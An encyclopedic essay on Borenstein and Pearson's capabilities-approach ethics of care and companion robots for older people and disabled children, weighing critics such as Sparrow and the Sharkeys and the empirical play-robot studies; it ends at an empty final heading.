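# Jason Borenstein on care and companion robots for children, elders and people with disabilities

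## The authors, the robots and the capabilities approach

A care robot does or helps with tasks of looking after a person, such as lifting, reminding, monitoring or keeping company. A companion robot is one that people play with, talk to or bond with. Jason Borenstein, an ethicist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has written about both kinds since 2010, mostly with the philosopher Yvette Pearson of Old Dominion University. They judge a robot by whether it expands what the person it looks after is really able to do and be. They take this test from the capabilities approach, a theory of well-being and justice founded mainly by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

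### Borenstein and Pearson

Borenstein and Pearson both hold doctorates in philosophy from the University of Miami. Borenstein's first degree was in biology, and he has directed Georgia Tech's research ethics programs for graduate students since 2006, according to his Georgia Tech curriculum vitae, *Jason Borenstein, Ph.D.* In March 2023 he also became a program director at the National Science Foundation, a US research funding agency, where he handles grants for work on ethical and responsible research. Pearson has published on robots, reproductive ethics, genetic testing and crisis management. Old Dominion University's *Yvette Pearson* lists her current post as vice provost. Neither trained as an engineer, and their joint papers rely on experiments by roboticists and psychologists for evidence about how people behave around robots.

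Six joint works on robots matter here. In order of print they are:

- 2010: Borenstein and Pearson, in *Robot Caregivers: Harbingers of Expanded Freedom for All?*, propose the capabilities approach as a guide to designing and using care robots, so as to preserve or expand the freedom of care recipients.
- 2011: *Robot Caregivers: Ethical Issues Across the Human Lifespan*, a chapter in the MIT Press volume *Robot Ethics*, deals with the young and the old together. Its main worry, according to the review of the volume in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Robot Ethics*, is that people with impairments may end up with less human contact. (Some lists, Old Dominion's among them, date the chapter 2012. Stanford CIS (2011) had posted the book's contents by December 2011.)
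- 2013, online since September 2011: Pearson and Borenstein (2011), in *The Intervention of Robot Caregivers and the Cultivation of Children's Capability to Play*, argue that robots could open up play to children with impairments.
- December 2013: Borenstein and Pearson (2013), in *Companion Robots and the Emotional Development of Children*, turn to what life with such a robot may do to a child's emotions.
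- 2014: *Creating "Companions" for Children* is about appearance, including whether a child's robot should look human and whether it should have a gender.
- 2021: *The Impact of Robot Companions on the Moral Development of Children* is a chapter on whether robots could encourage kind behavior in children and discourage cruelty.

The two have also written together on conflicts of interest in university research, on human contact among older people (2016) and on robots in pandemics (2020). On the first page of the play paper, they state that they contributed roughly equally to it. They say this only of that paper, but each is first author on three of the six works, and nothing in the division of labor suggests that the philosophy came from only one of them, so the views belong to both.

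### The robots of about 2010

Amanda and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield became two of the best-known critics in this field. Their paper *Granny and the robots* sorts robots for older people by purpose into those that assist, those that monitor health and safety, and those that provide companionship. Borenstein and Pearson considered examples of all three, along with robots for children's play.

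The best-known companion was Paro, a robotic seal. The philosopher Dall'Agnol, in *Caring Robots*, describes it as a fur-covered machine that responds to petting. Such a robot appeals to nursing homes because, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Cold Comfort* notes, it offers some of the benefits of a therapy animal without the trouble of keeping a live one. Sony's robot dog AIBO was first used for entertainment and later in therapy as well. Researchers compared robotic dogs with living ones in nursing homes and reported in 2008 that the robots, too, could reduce loneliness. Neither Paro nor AIBO does any physical work, so if they provide care at all, they do it by being present and reacting.

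Care-O-bot 3, from Germany, and CareBot, from the United States, were a different kind of robot, intended to lift objects and hand out medication. Dall'Agnol mentions others with only one or a few tasks: My Spoon, an automatic feeding robot, and Wakamaru, a household robot that could remind its user to take medicine and call the emergency services after a fall.

The play robots were mostly research equipment. One Austrian group had built a toy robot that children with physical impairments could operate to play. Another team gave preschool children with disabilities tasks involving a robot and watched what they could manage. In roboticist Maja Matarić's studies, a robot named Bandit interacted with autistic children while researchers observed whether the children also turned more to the people in the room.

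Pearson and Borenstein wrote in 2011 that robot caregivers typically reached only small groups under experimental conditions. They cited the philosopher Shannon Vallor's judgment that most "carebots" were still in development, though a few had reached a second generation. They added that public debate was mainly about old people, because countries such as Japan and Germany were aging. They also acknowledged that many studies were short and took place in controlled settings, and that roboticists, who might be too fond of the technology, had run a good number of them. So when they write that a robot caregiver "could" do something for a child or an elder, they are usually extrapolating from a short trial of a simpler machine.

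### Resources, capabilities and functionings

Sen and Nussbaum distinguish between what people have and what people can do. Because of this distinction, they would find several obvious tests of whether a care robot benefits its user incomplete: whether the user has access to the robot, whether the user is satisfied with it, and whether some measurable outcome improves, such as pills taken on time.

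A resource is anything a person can use, such as money, a school, a wheelchair or a robot. A functioning is something the person actually does or is, like being well nourished, moving about or playing. A capability lies between the two and is the real opportunity to achieve the functioning, whether or not the person takes it up.

Suppose two women own the same model of wheelchair. One works in a building with ramps, the other in a building with six steps up to its only door. They have equal resources, but only the first can get to her desk. If she chooses to stay at home one day, she still has the capability to get there. Anyone who recorded only where the two women were that day would find both at home and conclude that they were equally well off.

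Personal characteristics matter in the same way as surroundings such as the ramp. The Austrian trial of the toy robot, which Pearson and Borenstein discuss, was mainly for children with physical impairments. One boy, who had cognitive as well as physical impairments, apparently found the robot hard to use well, so the same machine gave him less opportunity than it gave the others. For autistic children, a noisy robot may be worse than none, since loud noises tend to upset them. A designer therefore cannot judge a robot's value from its specifications alone, and a health service does not treat families equally just by giving each one an identical robot. Pearson and Borenstein make a similar point about computers. They care about the range of options a person can choose from, which guaranteed access to a computer or skill with one program does not secure.

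They also ask caregivers to separate the limits that come from poor institutions from those that come from the impairment itself. A child may be unable to read, they say, because there is no school or because of a mental impairment, for which they give severe cerebral palsy as the example. This is a poor example, because cerebral palsy is a disorder of movement, and some children with a severe form of it can learn to read if somebody gives them a way to show it. If two sympathetic philosophers can mistake the cause of that limit, a tired parent or a busy clinician can too, so it is safer to presume that the surroundings are at fault until someone has tried to change them.

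Pearson and Borenstein cite a study of a robotic arm that illustrates the difference between capability and functioning. Kim and colleagues gave the arm to people with spinal cord injuries for three weeks. Automatic mode did the tasks faster and with less effort from the users, but they rated manual control as better. Judged by functionings alone, automatic mode is better because the object arrives sooner, but the users apparently also cared about controlling the arm themselves. Pearson and Borenstein suggest letting users switch between the two modes, which is consistent with valuing people's options as well as results.

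### Nussbaum's list

Sen has declined to draw up a fixed list of the capabilities that matter. Nussbaum has drawn one up, and Borenstein and Pearson rely on it. Her ten central capabilities are:

- life, meaning a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely and being safe from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, including attachments to other people and to things
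- practical reason, the ability to form and revise a plan for one's own life
- affiliation, or living with others and having their respect
- living in relation to other species
- play, which covers laughter and recreation
- control over one's political and material environment

On Nussbaum's view, a decent society brings each person up to a threshold in all ten capabilities, and a surplus in one does not make up for a shortfall in another. If a machine keeps an old man fed, clean and medicated, but his relatives stop visiting because the machine is there, his gain in bodily health does not cancel his loss of affiliation. Nussbaum would say he lacks something he is owed.

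The list also makes play harder to overlook by placing it alongside health. When money or time runs short, families and institutions drop recreation first, and without such a list it would be hard to say what is wrong with that.

Pearson and Borenstein give two further reasons for preferring the capabilities approach to older theories. Deontology, which starts from duties, can put too much weight on the capacity for rational thought, which is a problem when considering small children and adults with dementia. Utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize welfare, has trouble with people who have learned to be content with very little.

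The capabilities approach doesn't settle whether care robots are a good thing, because people can use the same list to assess a particular robot in a particular home and still disagree. Amanda Sharkey, who is far warier of care robots than Borenstein and Pearson are, adopts the same ten capabilities in *Robots and Human Dignity* and finds that robots could either widen or narrow older people's access to these capabilities. She also concludes that the approach needs further work, including empirical study, before it properly fits the last part of life.

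### Why children are different

For adults, Nussbaum generally makes the capability the goal and leaves the functioning up to the individual. People should have a real opportunity to vote, for instance, but nobody should force them to. For children, she sometimes makes the functioning itself the goal, and schooling is the standard example. A seven-year-old who has the chance to learn to read but declines it will grow into an adult with far fewer opportunities, so adults may require the child to learn. Pearson and Borenstein follow her in holding that children should have to do the things that make them literate and physically and emotionally healthy.

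Play fits this pattern less well, because a child who is ordered to play is hardly playing. Nussbaum observes that the ability to play does not develop by itself. In some cultures girls get no chance to play, and they may not know how to when the chance finally comes. Children acquire the capability by exercising it. Pearson and Borenstein apply this to children with impairments, whose days can fill up with treatment and basic care. They argue that adults have a duty to provide the time, setting and means for play, and they see a role for robots in meeting it.

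### Adaptive preference

An adaptive preference is one that a person has lowered to fit poor circumstances. Nussbaum has written about women in developing countries who described their health and nutrition as good while showing physical symptoms of malnourishment. They had little experience of anything better and had adjusted their idea of "good" to what was available. A policymaker who relied on their answers would conclude that they needed no help.

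Care recipients are often in a position to adapt in this way, since many have depended on others for years and have few alternatives. Sharkey opens *Robots and Human Dignity* with an invented scene in which an old woman, without a human visitor for days, strokes a robot seal and tells it that at least it gives her life some meaning. In a satisfaction survey, she would rate the seal very highly. Her rating would accurately reflect how she feels, but it would be almost no evidence of whether she is living well, because her only alternative to the seal is being alone. In their chapter in *Robot Ethics*, the Sharkeys give the same warning about the good results reported for robot pets. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes them as saying that such outcomes "depend on the alternatives on offer."

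Reported satisfaction is therefore weak evidence, but the preference of somebody who has tried several kinds of help deserves much more weight than the praise of somebody who has had only one. Researchers can improve a survey by asking respondents what else they could have had, and by checking whether they keep choosing the robot once visitors, outings or a live animal are available.

The concept of adaptation can also be misused. An outsider who is certain that no sane person could be happy with a mechanical seal can dismiss every contented owner as a victim of adaptation, and people have long explained away what disabled people say about their own lives. Borenstein and Pearson need the concept to resist poorly supported claims of success, but if they used it without looking at the options a person actually has, they could override the people whose freedom they want to expand.

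## The 2010 case for robot caregivers, and its critics

In 2010 Borenstein and Pearson wanted the capabilities approach to guide both the design and use of care robots. They thought this would be especially valuable for people with impairments, who could then deal more effectively with the objects and people around them.

Whether a care robot makes someone freer depends on who controls it as well as how well it is designed. Suppose a robotic arm can feed a woman whose hands are too weak to hold a spoon. If she can start and stop the arm herself, she decides when to eat and how fast. But if the nursing home runs the arm on a timetable, she eats when the home finds it convenient and gains hardly any freedom, however well the arm is designed.

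Borenstein and Pearson wanted more freedom for caregivers too. In their 2011 paper on play, they supported this with a study by Murphy and colleagues of people looking after children with disabilities. Nearly all the caregivers reported harm to their physical or mental health, and they often neglected their own medical problems because they had too little time or nobody to take over. A robot that did some of the tasks competently would let such a person rest or see a doctor. Pearson and Borenstein wanted families to have robots as another option, and did not present them as the only remedy or the best one.

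They left safety out of the 2010 discussion, a large omission because a machine strong enough to lift a person could also crush one. They cited a 2009 survey on whether people would accept robots, in which Ezer and colleagues asked younger and older adults about having a robot do tasks in their homes, but warned that the sample of 177 people was small.

Borenstein and Pearson kept the same moral theory in their 2011 chapter on robot caregivers across the human lifespan, which Dall'Agnol describes as assuming a capability approach based on human flourishing. By then, critics had argued that care robots could leave care recipients with less human contact.

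### The case against

The critics, Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), argued in their paper *In the hands of machines* that robots would leave older people with less human company, and that offering them a robot's company instead was unethical. One was a philosopher at Monash University and the other an independent aged-care consultant.

Sparrow and Sparrow began with the finances of Australian homes for people with high care needs, where staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs and there were few ways to raise income from subsidies and fees. They argued that a manager who has to save money will therefore spend less on staff, and that a robot that can do part of a carer's job makes this easier. They accepted that many roboticists hoped to free carers for conversation and emotional support, but thought this naive because roboticists do not decide how many people a nursing home employs.

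Fewer staff would mean less company, because many frail people have regular human contact only with those who wash, lift and feed them or clean their rooms. Older Australians who lived alone spent more than 79% of their waking time in isolation. Sparrow and Sparrow objected even to floor-cleaning robots, because replacing cleaners would also reduce human contact.

They also thought robots could reduce a person's sense of control. When a woman tells her cleaner where to put a chair, she gets it where she wants it and sees another person take her wishes seriously. A robot would put the chair in the same place without giving her that recognition. This is a problem for Borenstein and Pearson, who hope robots will give people more control over their surroundings.

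Sparrow and Sparrow doubted that robots would save money, since care workers earn little and, unlike robots, pay for their own food and upkeep. If they are right, managers have no financial reason to replace these workers, and the economic argument applies only once robots become cheap and reliable enough to compete with them.

Their argument about deception does not depend on costs. It has four steps:

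1. A robot cannot care about anyone. It has no feelings, and it does not share the frailty and mortality that make a person's sympathy appropriate.
2. Someone who feels loved or cared for by a robot therefore holds a false belief about it, whether consciously or not.
3. People want to have friends and to be loved, and merely believing that they are loved does not satisfy this wish. Sparrow and Sparrow appealed here to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that feeds people pleasant illusions. Most of us would refuse to spend our lives in it.
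4. The robot therefore makes its user happier without making the user better off, and anyone who supplies it for this purpose intends a deception. That treats an older person as an object to manage, even if the aim is the person's happiness.

Some people enjoy a robot without any illusions about what it is. Sparrow and Sparrow acknowledged this, and compared it to having an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for company.

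Sparrow and Sparrow approved of robots that help staff turn bedridden residents or carry trays, provided that the home does not reduce its staff or the hours they give to care. For other robots, they proposed a test in which researchers would gather a representative sample of older people, give them time and access to experts on both sides, and ask whether they want robot carers. The choice must include realistic alternatives, such as more expensive human care or shorter visits from a human carer, both because almost anyone would prefer a robot to nothing and to guard against adaptive preferences. Sparrow and Sparrow predicted that older people would reject most of the proposed uses, although they acknowledged one trial in which participants had been enthusiastic about the robot.

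In *Robots in aged care*, Robert Sparrow later imagined a whole nursing home along these lines. Robots deliver packaged meals to the tables, a machine washes the residents, and a telemedicine robot connects them to medical staff in a call center in India. Some residents steer their robotic wheelchairs with a joystick or by voice, while other chairs seem to move their occupants around on their own. Borenstein and Pearson would care about that difference too, because only the residents who steer have gained the ability to go where they like.

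### Ten hours of human contact

An invented example shows the main point of disagreement about human contact. A nursing home resident has ten hours of human contact a week, nearly all of it with staff who wash and dress her, bring her meals and clean her room. The home buys a robot that does these tasks in place of staff for four of those hours.

If the staff spend those four hours with her, talking or taking her outside, she still has ten hours of contact. If the home cuts the posts, or keeps them but gives each carer more residents, she has six. Her weekly contact is 6 + 4*s* hours, where *s* is the share of the saved time that staff spend with her. If they spend half of it with her, she has eight hours.

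The robot and the tasks are the same in every case. Borenstein and Pearson hope *s* will be close to 1, while Sparrow and Sparrow expect it to be close to 0. The two pairs largely agree about what would be acceptable, because the Sparrows accept lifting robots and tray carriers only if staff hours do not fall, which amounts to *s* = 1. Their dispute over robots that do tasks is therefore mainly about how managers will behave.

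Pearson and Borenstein replied that robots do not have to make people neglectful, since someone who wants to avoid looking after a child can already use the television. They assumed that human caregivers would still be present a significant part of the time, and they found a robot that works independently of the main caregiver more troubling than one that assists.

This reply shows that a loss of contact is avoidable. That is enough to refute the word "inevitably", which Sparrow and Sparrow used about the replacement of staff, but not to show that the loss is unlikely. Sparrow and Sparrow have evidence that budgets give managers a reason to cut posts, and Borenstein and Pearson have no comparable evidence that managers will keep them. Some loss of contact is therefore more likely than none unless a rule prevents it.

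Public funders could make such a rule by paying only homes that do not cut staff hours when they bring in robots. Engineers cannot impose that condition, and a framework for designers will not reach the people who set the staff rota. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, criticize the whole field on similar grounds. They find that ethicists concentrate on what happens between a robot and its user, and so miss much of what matters when an institution introduces robots.

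Hours of human contact are also a crude measure. Sparrow and Sparrow would call any reduction in the little contact a resident has indefensible, but someone judging by capabilities could prefer eight hours that include some unhurried conversation to ten hours of being washed and dressed in a rush. Amanda Sharkey gives an example in *Robots and Human Dignity*: over the last year of his life, one man with dementia had visits from 106 carers. He had plenty of human contact, but his wife complained that sending so many strangers had violated his right to dignity.

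### What robots would replace

Many care recipients have never had the kind and patient nurse with whom critics tend to compare a robot. Borenstein and Pearson cited a 2008 *New York Times* report of violations at 94% of nursing homes, and a survey on families' abuse of relatives with dementia. The 94% figure doesn't measure neglect, since a home can break a regulation without neglecting anyone. Sharkey cites England's care regulator, which judged care to be poor in around 10% of cases in 2012–13. She also describes individual cases, including one in which a daughter's hidden camera recorded care workers handling her mother roughly and slapping her. A robot would not lose its temper or get tired, but Sharkey adds that it would have no compassion either.

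Mark Coeckelbergh defended care technology mainly by comparing it with existing care. His paper *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies* (Coeckelbergh 2009, in print 2010) used Nussbaum's list much as Borenstein and Pearson did. To the complaint that machines cannot really care, he replied that much human care also lacks deep feeling, because nurses have too many patients and too little time, and their profession expects some emotional distance. He argued that a standard high enough to exclude every robot would also exclude many present practices. He added that being treated like a thing may be less degrading when a machine does it than when a human being does.

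The preference for a robot's help could be strongest for intimate tasks. In *Granny and the robots*, the Sharkeys quote a woman who found her husband close to tears in the hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry, since the staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet whenever he asked would have spared him this. The Sharkeys suggest that some people might prefer a robot's help with using the toilet or bathing.

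Poor care is a reason to use robots for tasks that staff do badly or late, but a much weaker reason to trust the institutions that would run the robots. Sparrow and Sparrow also cite scandals in nursing homes, as evidence of what financial pressure does to care. A home that leaves people waiting because it employs too few nurses will be tempted to use a robot to employ even fewer. Coeckelbergh argues that robots could take over routine work, giving nurses more time for personal attention, but this again assumes that the nurses keep their jobs.

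### Is the robot's company a deception?

Pearson and Borenstein answered the charge of deception by observing that people accept it in many settings, including from actors, novelists and acquaintances who say they are fine when they are not. They also asked whether the designer, another person or the user is responsible when someone misjudges a robot.

The comparison with actors works only for people who know what they are watching. A resident who talks to Paro, the robotic seal, as she might talk to a character in a play has not been deceived. Coeckelbergh thinks most people are well aware that a robot is a robot, even when they respond to it as if it were human. For people who are aware of this, the second step of the Sparrows' argument fails. The Sparrows fall back on the claim that enjoyment without deception cannot do anyone lasting good, but this is a psychological claim that needs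 evidence, and they offer none.

People with dementia are the harder case. Borenstein and Pearson noted in 2010 that someone with severe dementia might be deceived by a robot caregiver, but might also mistake relatives for nursing staff. They are right, so removing robots would not remove confusion. But a manufacturer who gives a robot big eyes and a baby seal's cry intends people to respond to it as a living creature, while a visiting daughter does not intend to be mistaken for a nurse. Sparrow and Sparrow object to the manufacturer's intention, so the comparison does not fully answer them.

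Pearson and Borenstein cited the 2008 study of robotic and living dogs in nursing homes, by Banks and colleagues, as evidence of benefit. The study supports using a robot to reduce loneliness where residents cannot have a real dog. It does not support cutting staff, because it did not compare the robot with a regular human visitor. A fall in loneliness also does not answer the Sparrows, who accept that robots may make people happier but deny that this makes them better off.

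Paro may also bring people together. Sharkey repeats a story from its inventor, Takanori Shibata, about a woman with dementia who had not spoken for more than a year. She joined residents sitting around a table with the robot, pulled it toward her and began to talk about the farm where she grew up. Afterward she communicated a little with staff and family. This is one anecdote from someone with an interest in the product, but in it the robot gives people something to talk about, a use that Sparrow and Sparrow did not consider.

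The Sparrows' point about illusion exposes a gap in the capabilities approach. Coeckelbergh imagined a "Care Experience Machine" that gives patients the experience of receiving all the care they need without any human involvement. He found it easy to reject a machine that only makes people feel cared for, because care should restore their real abilities. It is harder to explain what would be wrong if the machine also gave them a convincing experience of having those abilities back. He preferred to require that capabilities be real, but conceded that this requirement adds something to the theory and that he could not fully justify it. Sharkey likewise observes that Nussbaum's list does not distinguish between real and virtual relationships. The Sparrows have a clearer position here than the defenders of robots, who need such a requirement to explain why a simulated friend does not satisfy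 the need for affiliation.

### What caregivers could lose

In 2011 Shannon Vallor emphasized the value of caregiving to the caregiver. As Pearson and Borenstein report her argument, people develop virtues such as empathy and reciprocity partly by looking after others. If they hand this work to robots, they may never develop these virtues, and may also lose some of Nussbaum's capabilities, namely affiliation, practical reason and emotions. Vallor did not oppose all care robots, and thought that in some settings they could help people continue to care for others.

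Her argument complicates the claim that robots free caregivers. On the capabilities approach, a son who could care for his father but chooses to pay for help still has the capability to care. But if he has never cared for anyone, he may not know how to begin when it matters, because people learn to care through practice, as they learn to play.

Pearson and Borenstein replied that robots might limit the damage done by adults who neglect their duties or perform them very badly. This is a reasonable point about care recipients, but Vallor was asking about caregivers. The study by Murphy and colleagues is a better answer, because exhausted people with untreated illnesses are less able to practice empathy. The number of hours a robot works matters for caregivers too. A robot that gives a daughter two nights of sleep a week may help her keep caring for her mother, while one that takes over entirely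 would deprive her of what Vallor values.

### Gains and losses on the same list

In *Robots and Human Dignity*, Amanda Sharkey checked each type of care robot for older people against Nussbaum's list. The table gives her main findings. (A robotic exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears to help with movement.)

| Type of robot | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive, such as lifting robots and robotic exoskeletons | Moving about freely, and so meeting people and going to concerts or religious services; less heavy lifting for carers | Humiliation if the robot handles a person like an object; injury if the user cannot control an exoskeleton safely; less contact with people |
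| Monitoring | Better health; video calls with family; free time and less anxiety for relatives | Intrusion; fewer visits in person; loss of free movement if the robot can stop someone from leaving |
| Companion | Something to be attached to; play; more conversation with other people | Less company, if others assume the robot has met the need; humiliation, if there is nothing else to do |

Most of the losses and many of the gains come from how people use the robot. This supports Borenstein and Pearson's decision to apply the approach to use as well as design. It also supports Coeckelbergh's argument that we have to judge robots case by case rather than reject them in advance, as he thought the Sparrows did. Sharkey herself wrote that the evidence about robot pets suggested the fear of isolation might be unnecessary, though she wanted more detailed studies.

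The list is less helpful when one robot causes both a gain and a loss. Sharkey imagines a man with mild dementia whose monitoring robot alerts his carers, or even blocks his way, when he tries to leave the house at night. The robot restricts his movement, but it may also allow him to stay in his own home for longer. Because Nussbaum rules out such trade-offs, on a strict reading either choice involves a wrong, and the family cannot use the approach to decide.

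Sharkey finds a partial solution in Nussbaum's later work. When a tragic choice is unavoidable, Nussbaum allows people to prioritize a capability that tends to open up others. The political theorists Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call this a "fertile functioning", and affiliation is one example. If affiliation comes first, a nursing home should put protecting its residents' ten hours of human contact ahead of most other benefits a robot could add.

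Wolff and de-Shalit based their work partly on interviews with disadvantaged people in Israel and Britain, and Sharkey suggests similarly asking older people which capabilities matter most to them and which trade-offs they would accept. She expects some items on Nussbaum's list, such as education and the right to seek work, to matter less late in life. Privacy is prominent in reports on the care of older people but has no entry of its own on the list. Her proposal is close to the poll that Sparrow and Sparrow wanted, and people with advanced dementia could not take part in either, although Sharkey expects companion robots to be especially beneficial for people with dementia.

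## Children, from 2011 to 2021: play, attachment and the look of robots

In 2011 Pearson and Borenstein applied the capabilities approach to children with impairments, concentrating on play, one of the ten capabilities on Nussbaum's list. Amanda and Noel Sharkey had already warned against robot nannies. Sherry Turkle of MIT, who studies how people relate to technology, had also warned that robots could draw children away from people.

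### Why play matters

Pearson and Borenstein value play partly because it builds other capabilities. Children who pick a game and see how it turns out practice making decisions when mistakes do little harm. Waiting for a turn also teaches them something about fairness and patience.

They also think play is good in itself, which matters most for children who will die young or never live independently. Teaching such a child to manage money makes little sense, but play is worthwhile now, whatever happens later.

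Disabled children often lose the chance to play without anyone intending it, because adults who are busy with their care start to see them only as patients. A parent may have no energy left for games, or may think games are not part of good care. Pearson and Borenstein cite research by Li and colleagues that links a lack of play among children with cancer to developmental delays and psychological problems.

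A robot could take over chores, leaving the parent time to play with the child, or it could play with the child itself. The child could then choose to play with the robot, with people, or with both. Pearson and Borenstein suggest that a child who rarely meets other children might learn about give and take from a robot that shares.

### What the play studies found

The clearest evidence comes from the Austrian toy robot, a motorized frame that picks up Lego bricks and presses them onto a board where the child directs. Kronreif, Prazak and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Assisted Playing for Severe Physically Handicapped Children*, describe how three disabled children got on with it:

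- A nine-year-old girl who could move only her head steered the robot with her mouth. In both sessions she played for more than an hour, building a single wall along the back of the board. She said she had enjoyed it because for the first time she could play by herself, without needing another person.
- An eleven-year-old boy who could not use his arms had little fun at first, partly because the robot's timing did not suit him. The team changed the settings, and four weeks later he enjoyed it much more.
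- A ten-year-old boy with a severe intellectual disability did not understand that his keys controlled the robot.

The girl's case supports Pearson and Borenstein's main claim, since she gained an opportunity she had never had before. They mention her as a sign that children might come to prefer robotic companions to people, but her case does not show that, because the machine was a tool for placing bricks and she liked playing unaided.

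Kronreif's *Robot Systems for Play in Education and Therapy of Disabled Children* describes a longer trial with six of these robots in Austrian educational institutions. In early results from schools and therapy centers, many children placed bricks faster, used more of the board and built more complex figures as the sessions went on. They had learned to work the robot, but these measures cannot show whether they had learned anything else.

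Pearson and Borenstein also report, from a 2004 paper by Prazak and colleagues, that children became too passive when the robot did too much. In their 2005 account, Kronreif and colleagues use "passive players" differently, for disabled children who watch while other people play for them. They also ask how much automation is useful, because automatic placing would make the robot easier for children with several impairments to use but leave them less to do. They describe no child whom automation had made passive. It is reasonable to worry about too much help, but these trials do not establish how much is too much.

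Pearson and Borenstein cite Poletz, Encarnação and colleagues (2010), *Robot skills and cognitive performance of preschool children*, to support the claim that robots can reveal hidden abilities. All eighteen children in this study were typically developing and aged three to five, though Pearson and Borenstein describe them as having impairments that made them "untestable". The children used switches to drive a Lego vehicle in two 20-minute sessions. All of them knocked over some blocks by driving the vehicle straight ahead with one switch, though one child kept hitting and releasing the switch instead of holding it down. Turning the vehicle before driving it at the blocks was much harder. The three-year-olds succeeded in 4 of 61 attempts and the five-year-olds in 39 of 43. Researchers can use these results to estimate roughly what a disabled child understands if the child can do the same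 task.

The finding that teachers had underestimated children comes from an earlier study, *School-Based Use of a Robotic Arm System by Children With Disabilities* (Cook, Bentz and colleagues, 2005). Children with very severe motor disabilities used a robotic arm to dig objects out of a tub of dry macaroni, in 12 to 15 school sessions over four weeks. All of them got better at operating the arm, though their gains in other skills varied. The "untestable" children took part in another study, in which ten disabled children played freely with Lego robots.

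Robots therefore revealed abilities that standard tests had missed. But Pearson and Borenstein also inferred that play with a robot need not, and perhaps should not, be highly structured. The evidence does not support this, because the teachers changed their minds after watching a structured task.

The robotic arm study they cite in favor of giving users control is also weaker than it looks. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues randomly divided ten adults with spinal cord injuries into two groups. One group clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it, and the other group steered the gripper themselves. On a scale from −3 to +3, mean satisfaction was 2.00 with automatic control and 2.19 with manual control. No participant tried both modes, so none could say which they preferred, and the difference is small enough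 that, with so few participants, it could easily be due to chance.

Another of their results is more useful to toy designers. In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), but in the manual group the link was weak (−0.30). People seem to tolerate their own clumsiness better than a machine's.

### The case against robot nannies

Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, objected to long hours of care by a machine, but not to robots as toys or as aids in therapy and science lessons. Companies in Japan and South Korea were developing childcare robots that could chat, recognize faces and show parents their child on a screen. The sellers of a talking Hello Kitty robot recommended it to people with little time to spend with their child.

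The Sharkeys' main argument is about attachment, the lasting bond between a young child and the main caregiver. For this bond to be secure, the caregiver has to notice the child's signals and respond promptly and appropriately. A robot could detect a crying face and react every time, but it could not tell whether the child was crying over a lost toy or because her parents had argued the night before, and these call for different responses. Psychologists have linked badly matched responses, such as playing with a baby who is tired, to insecure attachment. The Sharkeys concluded that a child who bonded with a robot caregiver would at best be insecurely attached, and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

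Testing this on children would be unethical, so the evidence is indirect. Dettling and colleagues found that children aged three to five had similar stress hormone levels whether they were at home with their mothers or in home-based day care with an attentive carer. Levels were higher in children who got less focused attention in group care. In Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, baby monkeys became attached to a cloth-covered dummy, clinging to it and exploring more bravely when it was there. But the dummy did not give them what they needed to develop, and they grew up rocking, clutching themselves and behaving abnormally toward other monkeys.

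Harlow's monkeys had no mother at all, so his experiments are evidence about near-exclusive care and say very little about an hour of play. The Sharkeys accepted this limit. They thought a couple of hours a day with a robot would probably do no more harm than television, provided adults were careful about what the robot was allowed to do.

They were more moderate about deception than Sparrow and Sparrow. They saw no harm in the illusion a puppet show creates, but thought an illusion became harmful when it lured a child into a false relationship or led parents to overestimate what a robot could do. Children are susceptible to such illusions. Turkle and colleagues introduced 60 children aged 5 to 13 to two MIT robots, Cog and Kismet. When Kismet did not answer, children explained that it was deaf, shy or asleep, and they seemed to keep their view of the robots even after the researchers showed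 them how the machines worked.

The Sharkeys also feared that robots would make neglect harder to prosecute. They describe a British case in which parents left a 16-month-old alone at home for up to three hours on about three occasions. The child came to no physical harm, but the court sentenced both parents to two years in prison. If a robot had been watching the child and could have called the parents back within a couple of minutes, the case against them would have been much weaker, even though the child would have had no more human company.

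Turkle worried about what children might stop learning. She thought that people sometimes use technology to give up on those with poor social skills, when they should try to work with them. She later had a similar concern about Cozmo, a toy robot designed to form emotional connections with its owners. Skolporten's *Should children form emotional bonds with robots?* quotes her warning that children without real human relationships may grow up "without the equipment for empathic connection."

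### Television, distracted parents and a second bond

Pearson and Borenstein replied that a child who prefers a robot's company need not worry us more than one who prefers television or video games. They thought the problem in each case was a lack of moderation, and that a robot might be better because it is interactive.

Hour for hour, the Sharkeys more or less agreed, but a robot may change the number of hours. Small children get restless in front of a screen, so a parent has to keep checking on them. The Sharkeys pointed out that a childcare robot will sell only if it lets parents stay away for longer than a video does, and its interactivity makes this possible. Pearson and Borenstein conceded that robots might make an existing social problem worse.

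Pearson and Borenstein also reinterpreted one of Turkle's examples, a 17-year-old who told her he would prefer a robot's undivided attention to that of his father, who was always busy with his wireless device. They thought such parents should change, but that this could take months or years, and that a robot might give the child some companionship in the meantime. This is a fair point about a child whose parent will not change, but it has the same weakness as defending care robots by pointing to bad nursing homes, because a robot that keeps the son content gives his father less reason to put the device down.

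They suggested that a child's attachment to a robot would do less harm if the child was also bonding with a main human caregiver. The Sharkeys thought so too. But this reply conflicts with the one about distracted parents. A robot is most useful as a companion when the parents are inattentive, and children of inattentive parents are the least likely to have the human bond that would reduce the harm.

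Borenstein and Pearson replied that whether deception is permissible depends on the context, which the Sharkeys had already accepted. The two pairs disagree about how easily adults can keep the context harmless. Children kept treating Kismet as a possible friend after seeing how it worked, so telling a child the truth about a robot is not enough.

Pearson and Borenstein also borrowed Coeckelbergh's point that we have no direct access to other people's inner states either, so a child may be as wrong about a person as about a robot. This is true, but a child who misjudges her father's mood can find out, because he has a mood and can correct her.

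These disputes are hard to settle with data. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (2022) notes a lack of long-term studies of children's social and emotional development with robots, partly because robots made for children were not built to hold up for more than a few weeks or months of interaction.

### Conditions for use

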